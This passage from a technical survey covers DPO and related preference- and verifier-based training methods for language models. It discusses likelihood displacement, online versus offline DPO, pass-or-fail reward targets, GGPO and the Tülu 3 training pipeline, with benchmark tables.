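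In this made-up example, each vector has two numbers, and DPO trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The direction is (2, 1) − (2, −1) = (0, 2). The last two columns show relative changes from a small step, ignoring changes to the token vectors themselves.

| Token | Vector | Starting probability | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | 60% | +1 | −0.1 |
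| Never (rejected) | (2, −1) | 10% | −1 | −2.1 |
| Yes | (−2, 2) | 30% | +2 | +0.9 |

A token's log-probability changes by the change in its score minus the average change, which is 1.1 here. "No" and "Never" have the same first number, which separates them from "Yes", so subtracting one from the other removes it. The remaining direction favors "Yes" even more than "No". DPO has widened the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but the model is now more likely to give the opposite answer, "Yes".

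The same thing happens in real models. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on a single prompt per run that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen token's probability fell by at least 21 percentage points in every run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

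Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but much of the probability moved to other spellings of "yes".

For longer responses, the team derived a similarity score from the hidden states. They sum the hidden states along each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. The theory predicts that pairs with a higher score cause more displacement. The team tested this by training models on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Chosen responses gained probability on the subsets with low scores and lost more probability as the scores rose.

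Pal and colleagues had suggested a simpler cause in 2024, that displacement occurs when the chosen and rejected texts differ by only a few edits. In the same test, edit distance didn't predict which subsets caused displacement. This is evidence against edit distance as a general explanation, but the test used UltraFeedback, which consists largely of chat responses. It provides little evidence about pairs of math solutions that differ only by one wrong digit.

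Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model had written both responses in each pair, and for more than 70% of the prompts both were refusals. DPO made one refusal less likely in order to favor the other, and probability moved to harmful answers. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer generally had lower similarity scores. Using a checking program helps here because it never pairs two correct solutions, but a correct and an incorrect solution can still be very similar.

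Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *3D-Properties*, based on the slope of the loss. If the rejected response is 100 times less likely than the chosen one, the loss is 100 times more sensitive to a change in the rejected response's probability than to an equal change in the chosen one's. They argue that DPO therefore ends up merely suppressing rejected responses. The calculation is correct for raw probabilities, but the slopes with respect to log-probabilities are always equal and opposite, as the gradient in the first section shows. The ratio therefore can't explain displacement without the effect of shared parameters. Yan and colleagues also note that the two responses often have many tokens in common.

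### Ways to prevent it

The supervised term works because it penalizes lowering the probabilities of both answers in a pair. Halving both probabilities leaves the DPO term unchanged but increases the supervised term.

With β = 0.1, α = 1 and a correct solution of 100 tokens, DPO starts by pushing the two log-probabilities apart with a gradient weight of 0.05 each, and the supervised term adds 0.01 to the push on the correct solution. By the time d reaches 5, DPO's weights have fallen to 0.0007, while the supervised term still contributes 0.01. Training then consists almost entirely of making the correct solution more likely. In the three-token example, a small supervised step on "No" would raise its probability and lower that of "Yes".

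Adding a supervised term doesn't always solve the problem as well as better data does. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals, but training with plain DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate further.

Yan and colleagues also tried giving the rejected response a smaller β than the chosen one, which slows the fall in the rejected response's probability. This improved performance on a poetry task up to a point, beyond which performance got worse.

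Their experiments also show that it matters who wrote the responses. They trained two Baichuan2 models on math pairs, using either the model's own solutions or outside ones. For the outside pairs, the chosen solutions came from the dataset and the rejected ones from Qwen1.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of answers that received full marks from GPT-4, averaged over two math test sets.

| Chosen solution | Rejected solution | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion |
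|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Own | Own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset | Own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Own | Qwen | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Both the smaller and the larger model did best when trained on pairs they had written themselves. Pairing a textbook solution with the model's own mistake, which Yan and colleagues describe as common practice, brought almost no improvement. But the larger model did nearly as well when both solutions in a pair came from outside, so the results don't show that outside solutions always do harm.

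### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

Even a model's own solutions become outdated as it learns. Lanchantin and colleagues measured how much this matters by keeping the DPO loss fixed and varying how often they updated the model that generates the solutions.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems from NuminaMath. They first removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems, which left about 261,000, and set aside 1,980 for validation and 1,980 for testing. They checked answers with Math-Verify, which treats equivalent forms such as 2/4 and 0.5 as equal. For each problem with both correct and incorrect solutions, they picked one of each at random to form a preference pair. About half the problems in a batch had only correct or only incorrect solutions, so the researchers skipped them in training.

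The team compared offline and online DPO with two semi-online versions, which updated the solution-writing model every 100 or 10 steps. They also trained with online GRPO. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over 50 answers per problem.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the instruct model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
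| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Online DPO scored slightly higher than GRPO on two test sets and slightly lower on the third. The standard errors are about 1.2 points on Math500, 0.5 on NuminaMath and 5 on AMC23, so these differences could easily be noise. Offline DPO trailed online DPO by 5.0, 3.2 and 4.1 points. DPO caught up with GRPO when it used the same loss on fresh solutions, which suggests that the loss was not what held offline DPO back. Comparing only offline DPO with GRPO would not have shown this.

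They didn't even have to be very fresh. Updating the solution-writing model once every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every time.

In the math runs, offline DPO kept the reference policy fixed, while semi-online and online DPO updated it along with the model that writes the solutions. Some of their gain could come from the looser limit this puts on how far the policy can move. Updating the reference policy also kept online training stable. Without the updates, responses could become extremely short and accuracy fell.

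A second experiment avoided this confound by keeping the reference policy fixed in every run. The team trained the same model on ordinary chat prompts, with a reward model choosing the best and worst responses. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge and a correction for length, offline DPO won 53.2% of comparisons, GRPO 75.2% and online DPO 83.1%. Fresh responses made a large difference even with a fixed reference policy, at least on chat.

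The version of GRPO in these experiments was also unusually close to DPO. It subtracted the group's average reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation, and it didn't average over the tokens of a response. It took one update per group, so clipping had no effect. The similar scores therefore fit the previous section's theorem about shared directions, but they are weaker evidence about versions of GRPO that keep the division and the token averages.

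Training DPO on every pairing of a correct solution with an incorrect one did no better than using a single random pair, so discarding the other solutions wasn't what limited DPO. Adding GRPO's loss to this all-pairs version didn't help either.

The supervised term that had been so important for Pang and colleagues also didn't help when Lanchantin and colleagues tried it in semi-online and online training. They attribute this to the correct solutions not losing much probability there. Training on fresh solutions may reduce displacement, since a wrong answer that gains probability can soon appear in a new pair as the rejected response. The two studies also used very different models, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

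Online DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly. On math, the model's choice of next token became much less varied in every semi-online and online run, including the GRPO runs. The team added a reward for variety, but this did not reliably prevent the decline.

DPO reduces all feedback to pairs, which made it easy to combine math and chat in one run. The resulting model scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge. A model trained only on math scored 58.7% on Math500, and a model trained only on chat scored 62.8% on AlpacaEval.

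### Later results and the cost of training

*Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that learn to verify code, is the clearest exception to the finding that offline DPO falls behind. The team sampled 100 outputs for each prompt, checked them automatically, and used them as a fixed dataset for DPO. At the larger model sizes, this offline training rivaled fully online GRPO.

The stored outputs resembled what the models would have written during online training, but that can't fully explain the result, because Lanchantin and colleagues' offline solutions also came from the model itself. The number of samples may have helped. If each output has a 2% chance of being correct, a set of 100 contains at least one correct output 87% of the time, compared with 15% for a set of eight. Offline DPO could then learn from hard prompts for which a small set usually contains no correct output.

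*Aletheia* also suggests that the quality of the rejected response matters most when a program checks the answers. Every chosen response is correct, so only the rejected responses vary in how much the model can learn from them. *DiARC* (2026) makes a similar argument about pairs for abstract visual puzzles, where many wrong answers look plausible but break the puzzle's rule. Comparing such an answer directly with a correct one shows the model which mistakes to avoid.

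The main reason to stay offline is to avoid generating text during training, which is slow. A model generates a response one token at a time, so 1,000 tokens take 1,000 sequential steps, but it can process all the tokens of an existing response at once. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) concludes that DPO's training loop therefore takes about as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, while PPO and GRPO have to generate text inside the loop.

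Turning verified answers into preference pairs still requires sampled solutions, but developers can produce them separately from training. Pang and colleagues generated 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem, about 225,000 per round, on eight older V100 GPUs and trained on 64 A100s.

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) compares hardware more directly. Three rounds of DPO ran on eight H100 GPUs for every model size, while RLVR used 16 for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and 32 for the one with 7 billion. Total compute also depends on how long the GPUs run.

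Semi-online training keeps part of this saving. If the solution-writing model gets new weights every 100 updates, it can generate the solutions for all 100 in parallel, without waiting for the trainer. DPO also trains on only two responses per prompt, which takes less memory than training on a whole GRPO group. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and eight for generating solutions.

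### Rankings from several verifiers

A single check can only pass or fail a response, but many tasks have several checks, such as the tests for a program or the rules for an essay. Developers usually combine the results into one number, either by rewarding only responses that pass everything or by counting the passes. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) instead presents partial-order likelihood policy optimization (POLPO), which ranks one response above another only if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more.

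Among the four programs, A ranks above the others and D below them. Suppose C passes the one test that B fails. B passes more tests in total, but each program passes at least one test that the other fails, so POLPO doesn't rank either above the other.

Two full rankings fit these results: (A, B, C, D) and (A, C, B, D). POLPO calculates the probability of each under the Plackett-Luce model, with DPO's implicit rewards as the scores, and adds the two probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the sum. These are the weights in the first update, again leaving out β.

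| Feedback | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by number of tests passed | 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| POLPO, order of B and C left open | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −1.08 |

C now gains as much as B, because C passes a test that B fails. Unlike the models for ties in the section on rankings, POLPO doesn't pull the implicit rewards of B and C together. If the strict check is the only test and only A passes it, the loss reduces to the probability that A comes first.

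POLPO is an online method. In the coding experiments, the model wrote eight new responses to each prompt, and computing POLPO's loss made training less than 0.1% longer than with GRPO.

The first test was an artificial task based on FizzBuzz, a programming exercise. For every number from 1 to 60, the program had to print "Fizz" if the number was divisible by 3, "Buzz" if divisible by 5, "FizzBuzz" if divisible by both, and otherwise the number itself. Each number was a separate check. A small model had to fill in only three rules, but just two of about 5.5 million possible programs were correct. The team also tested the divisor pairs 3 and 7, and 3 and 11.

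In all five runs for each pair of divisors, POLPO learned to write a correct program at least 90% of the time after about 100,000 attempts. GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward never reached 90% within 512,000 attempts. With the share of passed checks as its reward, GRPO reached 90% in three of the five runs for two of the pairs and in one of the five for the third.

The case of 3 and 11 shows what went wrong. The only number up to 60 divisible by both is 33, so a program that fails just on 33 still passes 59 of 60 checks, or 98.3%. After 153,600 attempts, GRPO's programs passed 98.1% of the checks on average, but had a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right.

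Tests with language models gave smaller gains. The table shows the percentage of responses that met every requirement. MBPP and APPS are programming tasks, and the other three test whether a model follows several instructions at once. MathIF also requires a correct answer to a math problem. "DPO on pairs" uses the same comparisons as POLPO but applies the ordinary DPO loss to each.

| Task and model | GRPO, all-or-nothing | GRPO, share of checks passed | DPO on pairs | POLPO |
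|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 39.7 | 44.7 |
| MBPP, Qwen3-4B | 66.5 | 66.6 | 66.3 | 67.9 |
| APPS, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 23.6 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 25.9 |
| IFM5, Qwen3-4B | 56.4 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| MulDimIF, Qwen3-4B | 88.3 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| MathIF with reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B | 22.6 | 30.7 | 31.9 | 33.8 |

The DPO column also tests whether DPO can match GRPO when both train on fresh responses. DPO scored lower than GRPO on all three coding rows, though only slightly lower on the 4-billion-parameter model. On instruction following, DPO was clearly ahead on IFM5, slightly ahead on MathIF and roughly level on MulDimIF. Online DPO's small lead in Lanchantin and colleagues' math experiment therefore doesn't hold everywhere, but GRPO has no general advantage either.

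POLPO scored highest in every row. Its lead over DPO on the same comparisons was large for the smaller coding models and close to zero on IFM5. A ranking loss did better here than in the earlier experiments, where Plackett-Luce DPO did about as well as DPO on all pairs. On MBPP, the team also ran POLPO's loss on rankings by the number of passed tests, which scored 42.0% on the small model and 67.4% on the larger one, so leaving conflicting results unranked helped the small model more.

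Some of these leads are uncertain. The MBPP, IFM5 and MulDimIF figures are averages of three training runs, but the APPS result comes from one. After training on another set of coding problems, also in a single run, POLPO did best on three of four outside tests and tied with GRPO on the fourth. Its lead on the stricter version of HumanEval was three problems out of 164.

POLPO can learn from a group in which every program fails at least one test, as long as one program ranks above another. If B, C and D are the only samples, B and C still rank above D. But if each program passes a different test and fails the rest, no program ranks above another, and POLPO learns nothing from the group. Yamashita and colleagues suggest looking for sampling methods that make such groups less common.

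## Pass-or-fail rewards fitted without pairs

A program's pass-or-fail result for a single response can set an exact training target if the developer also knows how often the reference policy passes the check. With rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, that pass rate determines the partition function Z(x).

### The partition function with two rewards

Let p be the probability that a response from the reference policy passes. In the sum for Z(x), a passing response contributes its reference probability times exp(1/β), and a failing one contributes its reference probability times exp(0), which is 1. Passing responses have a total probability of p and failing ones 1 − p, so

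Z = 1 − p + p · exp(1/β)

A response's log-ratio should equal its reward divided by β, minus log Z. This gives only two targets per prompt:

target for a pass: 1/β − log Z

target for a failure: −log Z

Under the strict check, only program A passes, so p is 0.25. With β = 1, Z is about 1.43 and log Z about 0.36. The target log-ratio is 0.64 for a pass and −0.36 for a failure. A passing response therefore becomes 1.9 times as likely and a failing one 0.7 times as likely, which raises the pass rate from 25% to about 48%. If several programs were correct, each would become 1.9 times as likely, so they would keep their relative proportions from the reference policy.

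The two targets differ by 1/β, whatever p is, and a pair of one pass and one failure can supply only that difference. With β = 1, log-ratios of 0.64 and −0.36 have the right difference, but so do −2 and −3, where both responses lose most of their probability. The pass rate determines which values are correct.

The targets at β = 0.1 show how much this matters. The difference is 10 in every row.

| Reference pass rate | Target for a pass | Target for a failure | Pass rate of the optimal policy |
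|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | −9.3 | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 1.4 | −8.6 | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 3.9 | −6.1 | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | −3.1 | 95.7% |

A correct answer to an easy problem should become about twice as likely, and a correct answer to a very hard one almost a thousand times as likely. KTO can't make this distinction because its reference point is shared across problems.

### Errors in the estimated pass rate

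Developers have to estimate p by sampling from the reference policy, and this works worst on hard problems. If the true pass rate is 2%, eight samples contain no correct answer 85% of the time. The estimate is then zero, so Z comes out as 1. At β = 0.1, the target for a pass becomes 10 instead of 3.9, and the target for a failure becomes 0 instead of −6.1.

A log-ratio of 10 would make each correct answer about 22,000 times as likely. That is impossible here, because the correct answers have a combined probability of 2% and so together can become at most 50 times as likely. The error affects training when a correct answer comes from outside the eight samples, such as from a textbook or a later version of the policy. If the developer trains only on the eight failures, the target of 0 matches the starting log-ratio and the model learns nothing from the problem.

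If one of the eight answers is correct, the error is in the other direction. The estimate is then 12.5% and the target for a pass is 2.1, which would raise the pass rate only to 16%. No result from eight samples gives a target near 3.9.

When β is small, the error in the target is roughly the relative error in the estimated pass rate. Keeping the standard deviation of this error to 0.1 takes about 300 samples at a pass rate of 25% and about 4,900 at 2%. The target is much easier to estimate when β is larger. At β = 1 and a pass rate of 2%, the target for a pass is 0.97, and estimating the pass rate as zero would only raise the target to 1. But the optimal policy at β = 1 would solve the problem only 5% of the time.

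### QRPO for rewards with few values

QRPO's usual formula for Z fails for a pass-or-fail check because the rewards constantly tie. The alternative by Matrenok and colleagues, which counts how often each value occurs, still converts rewards to quantiles, and with two values this changes the problem considerably. A pass scores at least as well as every reference response, so its quantile is 1. A failure scores at least as well as the other failures, so its quantile is 1 − p. The gap between a pass and a failure therefore shrinks from 1 to p, and the partition function becomes

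Z = (1 − p) · exp((1 − p)/β) + p · exp(1/β)

At β = 0.1 and a pass rate of 2%, the two target log-ratios differ by only 0.2 instead of 10, so the optimal policy would raise the pass rate only to 2.4%. At a pass rate of 90%, the targets differ by 9. Quantiles give the weakest training signal on the hardest problems, whereas GRPO's division by the standard deviation strengthens the signal from a rare success.

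The quantile version avoids impossible targets. If the estimated pass rate is zero, passes and failures both get a quantile of 1 and a target of 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem but isn't pushed toward a log-ratio of 10. Matrenok and colleagues derived this version for completeness and leave open how sensitive it is to noise. Their coding experiment used the share of tests passed, so it didn't test the two-value case. A developer who has estimated p could also skip the quantiles and fit the rewards of 1 and 0 directly.

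### A*-PO

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, do fit the rewards directly. Their method, A*-PO, has two stages. It first draws eight responses per prompt from the reference policy and estimates

V* = β · log Z = β · log(1 − p + p · exp(1/β))

V*, the value of the KL-penalized objective at the optimal policy, is the threshold that DRO trains a second network to predict. In the second stage, the current policy generates one new response per prompt, and training minimizes DRO's squared error with the estimated V* as a fixed threshold. This stage therefore needs neither GRPO's groups of responses nor PPO's second network.

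In practice, Brantley and colleagues use two different values of β, 0.5 for estimating V* and 0.001 for the regression. If one of the eight reference responses passes, V* is 0.29, so a pass starts 0.71 above this threshold and a failure 0.29 below it. Using 0.001 in both stages would put the threshold at 0.998, so training would mostly make failures less likely, as in QRPO's best chat runs. With the two different values, however, the target log-ratio for a pass is about 700. No response to this prompt can reach that, so the regression never fits the exact solution.

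The method can still work because the responses are fresh, so a wrong threshold adds noise but doesn't change the average update, as the discussion of DRO noted. It would change the average if the responses were stored, so A*-PO's success with eight samples doesn't show that eight are enough offline.

Noise still matters when each prompt gets only one response. Brantley and colleagues varied the number of reference samples from 1 to 32 and found that accuracy rose up to about eight samples. Lowering the first β from infinity toward 1/8 also helped. At infinity, V* is the average pass rate. As β approaches zero, V* becomes 1 if any sample passed and 0 otherwise.

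The main experiment trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 competition problems from MATH. The table gives percent accuracy on the 500-problem test set MATH500 and the training time for the largest model on four H100 GPUs.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Hours, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 50.8 | 62.8 | – |
| PPO | 57.0 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 20.5 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 58.0 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
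| REBEL | 57.8 | 67.0 | 74.6 | 14.7 |
| A*-PO | 57.8 | 66.2 | 76.2 | 11.0 |

The accuracies are too close to show which method is best. A*-PO's lead of 1.6 points on the largest model amounts to eight problems. The difference in time is clearer, and A*-PO's 11 hours include its first stage. A*-PO also stayed closest to the reference policy at every model size. In a test with responses of up to about 16,000 tokens, it took 49 hours, compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO, and all three had similar average accuracy.

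Brantley and colleagues also tried dropping every problem on which all eight reference samples failed. This cut training time by 28% and slightly raised accuracy on MATH500. They argue that reinforcement learning rarely teaches a model to solve problems it could never solve before. But the filter also removes 85% of problems that the model solves 2% of the time.

Their theory has a similar restriction. It guarantees a nearly optimal policy only if the reference policy's pass rate is above some minimum on every prompt. The part of the bound that comes from estimating V* grows as this minimum falls, and halving that part takes 16 times as many samples.

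### AGRO and Gibbs-gap policy optimization

A developer can avoid estimating the pass rate by comparing several responses to the same prompt. Define a response's adjusted reward as

R = reward − β · log-ratio

At the optimal policy, the adjusted reward R equals β log Z for every response to a prompt. For the strict check at β = 1, program A's adjusted reward is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, and each failing program's is 0 + 0.36 = 0.36. Training can therefore aim to make the adjusted rewards equal across a prompt's responses without knowing β log Z.

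AGRO, a method by Tang, Cohen and colleagues, minimizes the variance of R within a group of responses. This variance is proportional to the average squared difference over all pairs in the group, so AGRO's loss is REBEL's loss applied to every pair. The pairs include those of a pass and a failure, whose log-ratios should differ by 1/β, and those of two passes, whose log-ratios should be equal.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, measure the inequality differently. For a group of m responses, their loss is

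β · log( average of exp(R/β) ) − average of R

The loss is zero when all the adjusted rewards are equal and positive otherwise. For the four programs at the start of training with β = 1, it is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. Here 0.36 is the best possible value of the KL-penalized objective and 0.25 is its current value, so the loss equals the amount by which the objective can still improve. Zhang and Zhang prove that this holds whenever the responses come from the current policy and the group is large enough to represent all of the policy's responses.

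In Gibbs-gap policy optimization (GGPO), the gradient weight of a response is its share of the total of exp(R/β), minus 1/m. At a small β, the first update gives A a weight of 0.75 and each failing program −0.25. AGRO and GRPO also give A a positive weight and the failing programs negative ones. The three methods differ more in how they weight different problems. In groups of eight at a very small β, GGPO's total weight on correct answers is seven times as large when one response is correct as when seven are. GRPO's total is the same in both cases, and so is AGRO's while the log-ratios within a group are equal.

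GGPO also favors correct answers whose probability has grown least since the last copy of the reference policy. This could help preserve several ways of solving a problem.

GGPO and AGRO cannot use a single response, because a group of one has no differences in adjusted reward. In their experiments, Zhang and Zhang also discarded groups in which all responses passed or all failed.

### Training on stale responses

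The equation behind AGRO and GGPO holds for any response, whatever its source, and neither method uses importance weights. Policy-gradient methods usually use these weights, such as the probability ratios in GRPO, to correct for old responses. Over a long response, small changes at each token can multiply into very large or very small weights.

Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on math problems for 8,000 updates, with β = 0.01 and eight responses per prompt. They refreshed the model that writes the responses either every 8 updates or every 128. The table gives percent accuracy on five math benchmarks combined, averaged over three training runs.

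| Training | Refreshed every 8 updates | Refreshed every 128 updates |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6 | 39.0 |
| GRPO with truncated importance weights | – | 40.7 |
| AGRO | 45.1 | 40.9 |
| GGPO | 46.6 | 46.4 |

GGPO's lead of more than 5 points on the older responses is far larger than the standard deviations between runs, which are below 0.5 points. In single runs at intermediate settings, GRPO lost almost nothing until the interval exceeded 64 updates. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues, 2025) also found that GRPO with an outdated sampling model did as well as or better than ordinary GRPO. Moderately old responses are therefore not a serious problem for GRPO.

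GGPO's accuracy depends heavily on updating the reference policy, which Zhang and Zhang did every 160 updates. With a fixed reference, it fell from 46.6% to 33.0%. AGRO's accuracy fell only from 45.1% to 41.5%, and GRPO did equally well either way.

Zhang and Zhang point out that the gains from several exact rounds add up, as they do in REBEL. At β = 0.01, however, one round already multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^100, enough to bring almost any problem close to a 100% pass rate, so updating the reference probably helps for a different reason. With a fixed reference, the optimal policy has to keep the original proportions among correct answers, and GGPO counteracts any departure from them. Updating the reference gradually removes this constraint. In training, GGPO's weights were spread more evenly over correct answers when the reference was updated, which fits this explanation.

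GGPO improved the model's accuracy on its first attempt and also its chance of solving a problem within many attempts. In one run, a single answer from the trained model was right 46.6% of the time, about as often as the original model found at least one right answer in eight attempts (47.4%). With 32 attempts, the GGPO model solved 73.9% of problems, compared with 69.4% for GRPO and 62.7% for the original model.

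### Training on fixed responses

A separate experiment tested fully offline training, with no new sampling. The original Qwen3-1.7B-Base model generated about 100,000 responses, the checker marked them, and each method trained once on all of them. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy in percent, again averaged over three runs.

| Updates | GRPO | GRPO with truncated importance weights | AGRO | GGPO |
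|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| 80 | 37.6 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 54.8 |
| 160 | 38.4 | 57.9 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| 240 | 38.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 | 59.8 |
| 320 | 39.8 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| 400 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 46.4 | 48.3 |

A model can evidently learn a lot from a fixed set of checked responses. Three of the four methods raised accuracy by about 25 points within 240 updates. GGPO led at its peak, but by less than 2 points.

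Plain GRPO is a weak baseline here because it clips each token's probability ratio relative to the original model throughout training. The version with importance weights clips relative to a copy of the policy that it refreshes every eight updates. That difference may explain more of why it outperforms plain GRPO than the weights do.

All three successful methods deteriorated after 240 updates, and GGPO lost more than 11 points. As with QRPO, exact targets for stored responses don't control what happens to unseen ones. A developer would need to stop training at the right moment, and these peak figures come from the same benchmark used to identify that moment. With regularly refreshed responses, GGPO reached 72.4% on MATH-500, but that run had 20 times as many updates and far more data.

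Zhang and Zhang didn't include DPO in their comparison. They could have made DPO pairs from the same responses, because every group in the stored set contained at least one pass and one failure. So it remains unknown whether GGPO's finite targets improve on DPO's pairs when both train on the same checked answers.

The evidence also comes from small models. Zhang and Zhang trained a 4-billion-parameter model once, with regularly refreshed responses, and GGPO scored 57.0%, AGRO 55.8% and GRPO 55.5%. They ran the tests with stale and fixed responses only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and only on math problems with a reward of 1 or 0. Larger models might deteriorate later or less sharply when trained on stored responses, but these experiments didn't test that.

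## DPO and verifiable rewards in the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 training pipelines

Many developers use both DPO and reinforcement learning on the same model, one after the other, although research papers tend to compare them as alternatives. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, has documented two such pipelines, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, in unusual detail and released the data, the code and the model from each stage. Both pipelines use supervised fine-tuning first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The two teams overlap, so their agreement on this order is weaker evidence than agreement between independent developers.

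### Preference pairs in Tülu 3

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Supervised fine-tuning used about 940,000 prompts with example responses, covering chat, math, code, safety and other skills.

To make preference pairs, the team had four models answer each prompt. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen response, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. For some prompts, one of the answers came from the Tülu model. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 271,000 pairs and the 70-billion-parameter model on about 334,000.

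Turning ratings into pairs this way discards the size of the gap between ratings and most of the order among the four answers. The team tested whether extra pairs from the same answers would help, using the four responses that UltraFeedback has for each of 64,000 prompts. Increasing the dataset to 383,000 pairs, nearly all of the six possible pairs per prompt, barely changed average performance, while adding new prompts improved it. Zhao and colleagues had seen a large gain from using all pairs on Mistral-7B, so the benefit of extra pairs varies between setups.

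Some of the DPO pairs also had prompts with rules that a program can check, such as "write exactly three paragraphs". The team ran such checks on the chosen responses in more than 66,000 of these pairs and kept the roughly 26,000 pairs whose chosen response passed. About six in ten of the responses that GPT-4o had rated highest therefore broke a rule in their prompt. Training on the filtered pairs raised the score on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, by only 1 point and slightly lowered the average over all benchmarks. However, the team had checked only the chosen responses, and a pair contains no information about a rule that both responses follow.

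Another set of nearly 20,000 pairs had this contrast built in. For each pair, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its rules, and a response to the relaxed prompt became the rejected response to the original. These pairs improved IFEval significantly with little harm to the average. A model trained with DPO can evidently learn to follow checkable rules when one response in each pair follows them and the other doesn't.

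The team used a variant of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response and sets β to 5. For a response of 500 tokens, this is equivalent to a β of 0.01 in ordinary DPO. The derivation of DPO doesn't cover this change, because Z(x) cancels only if both log-ratios have the same coefficient, and here the coefficients differ whenever the two responses differ in length. In an early test, the variant was the only method that improved on the starting model, raising its average from 55.7 to 57.3. Ordinary DPO scored 55.2. But the team tried six settings for the variant, with results as low as 46.8, and only one for ordinary DPO.

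### The RLVR stage and the origin of the name

*Tülu 3* introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", but the idea is older. Lambert and colleagues describe their method as a simpler form of earlier work that trained models on their own correct solutions or on the results of running code. Their contribution was to use several kinds of checker in training a general-purpose model.

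Tülu 3's checkers gave a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The prompts were the 7,473 training problems from GSM8K, the 7,500 from MATH, and 14,973 instructions with checkable rules. The team used PPO, and its critic worked best when it started as a copy of a reward model, so they still trained a reward model even though its scores weren't part of the reward. Adding the reward model's scores to the checker's reward made the results noisier and lowered accuracy on GSM8K.

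The table shows scores after each stage. The safety score averages six tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

| Benchmark | 8 billion: fine-tuned | DPO | RLVR | 405 billion: fine-tuned | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
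| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO produced most of the small model's improvement in math, although its labels came from GPT-4o's ratings rather than an answer checker. For the largest model, DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points and RLVR then raised it by 7.4. DPO raised the 70-billion-parameter model's average score from 72.6 to 76.2, and RLVR left it unchanged. That model changed little during RLVR, probably because the learning rate was low.

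The gains from RLVR also came partly on tasks similar to its training data. It used prompts from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and prompts with the same types of rules as IFEval, and the team chose the final small model by its scores on MATH and IFEval.

With a reward of 10 and the small model's β of 0.05, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^200. Training stopped far short of that. Lambert and colleagues found that average scores usually fell as a model moved further from its starting point, and they used checkpoints from before each run ended.

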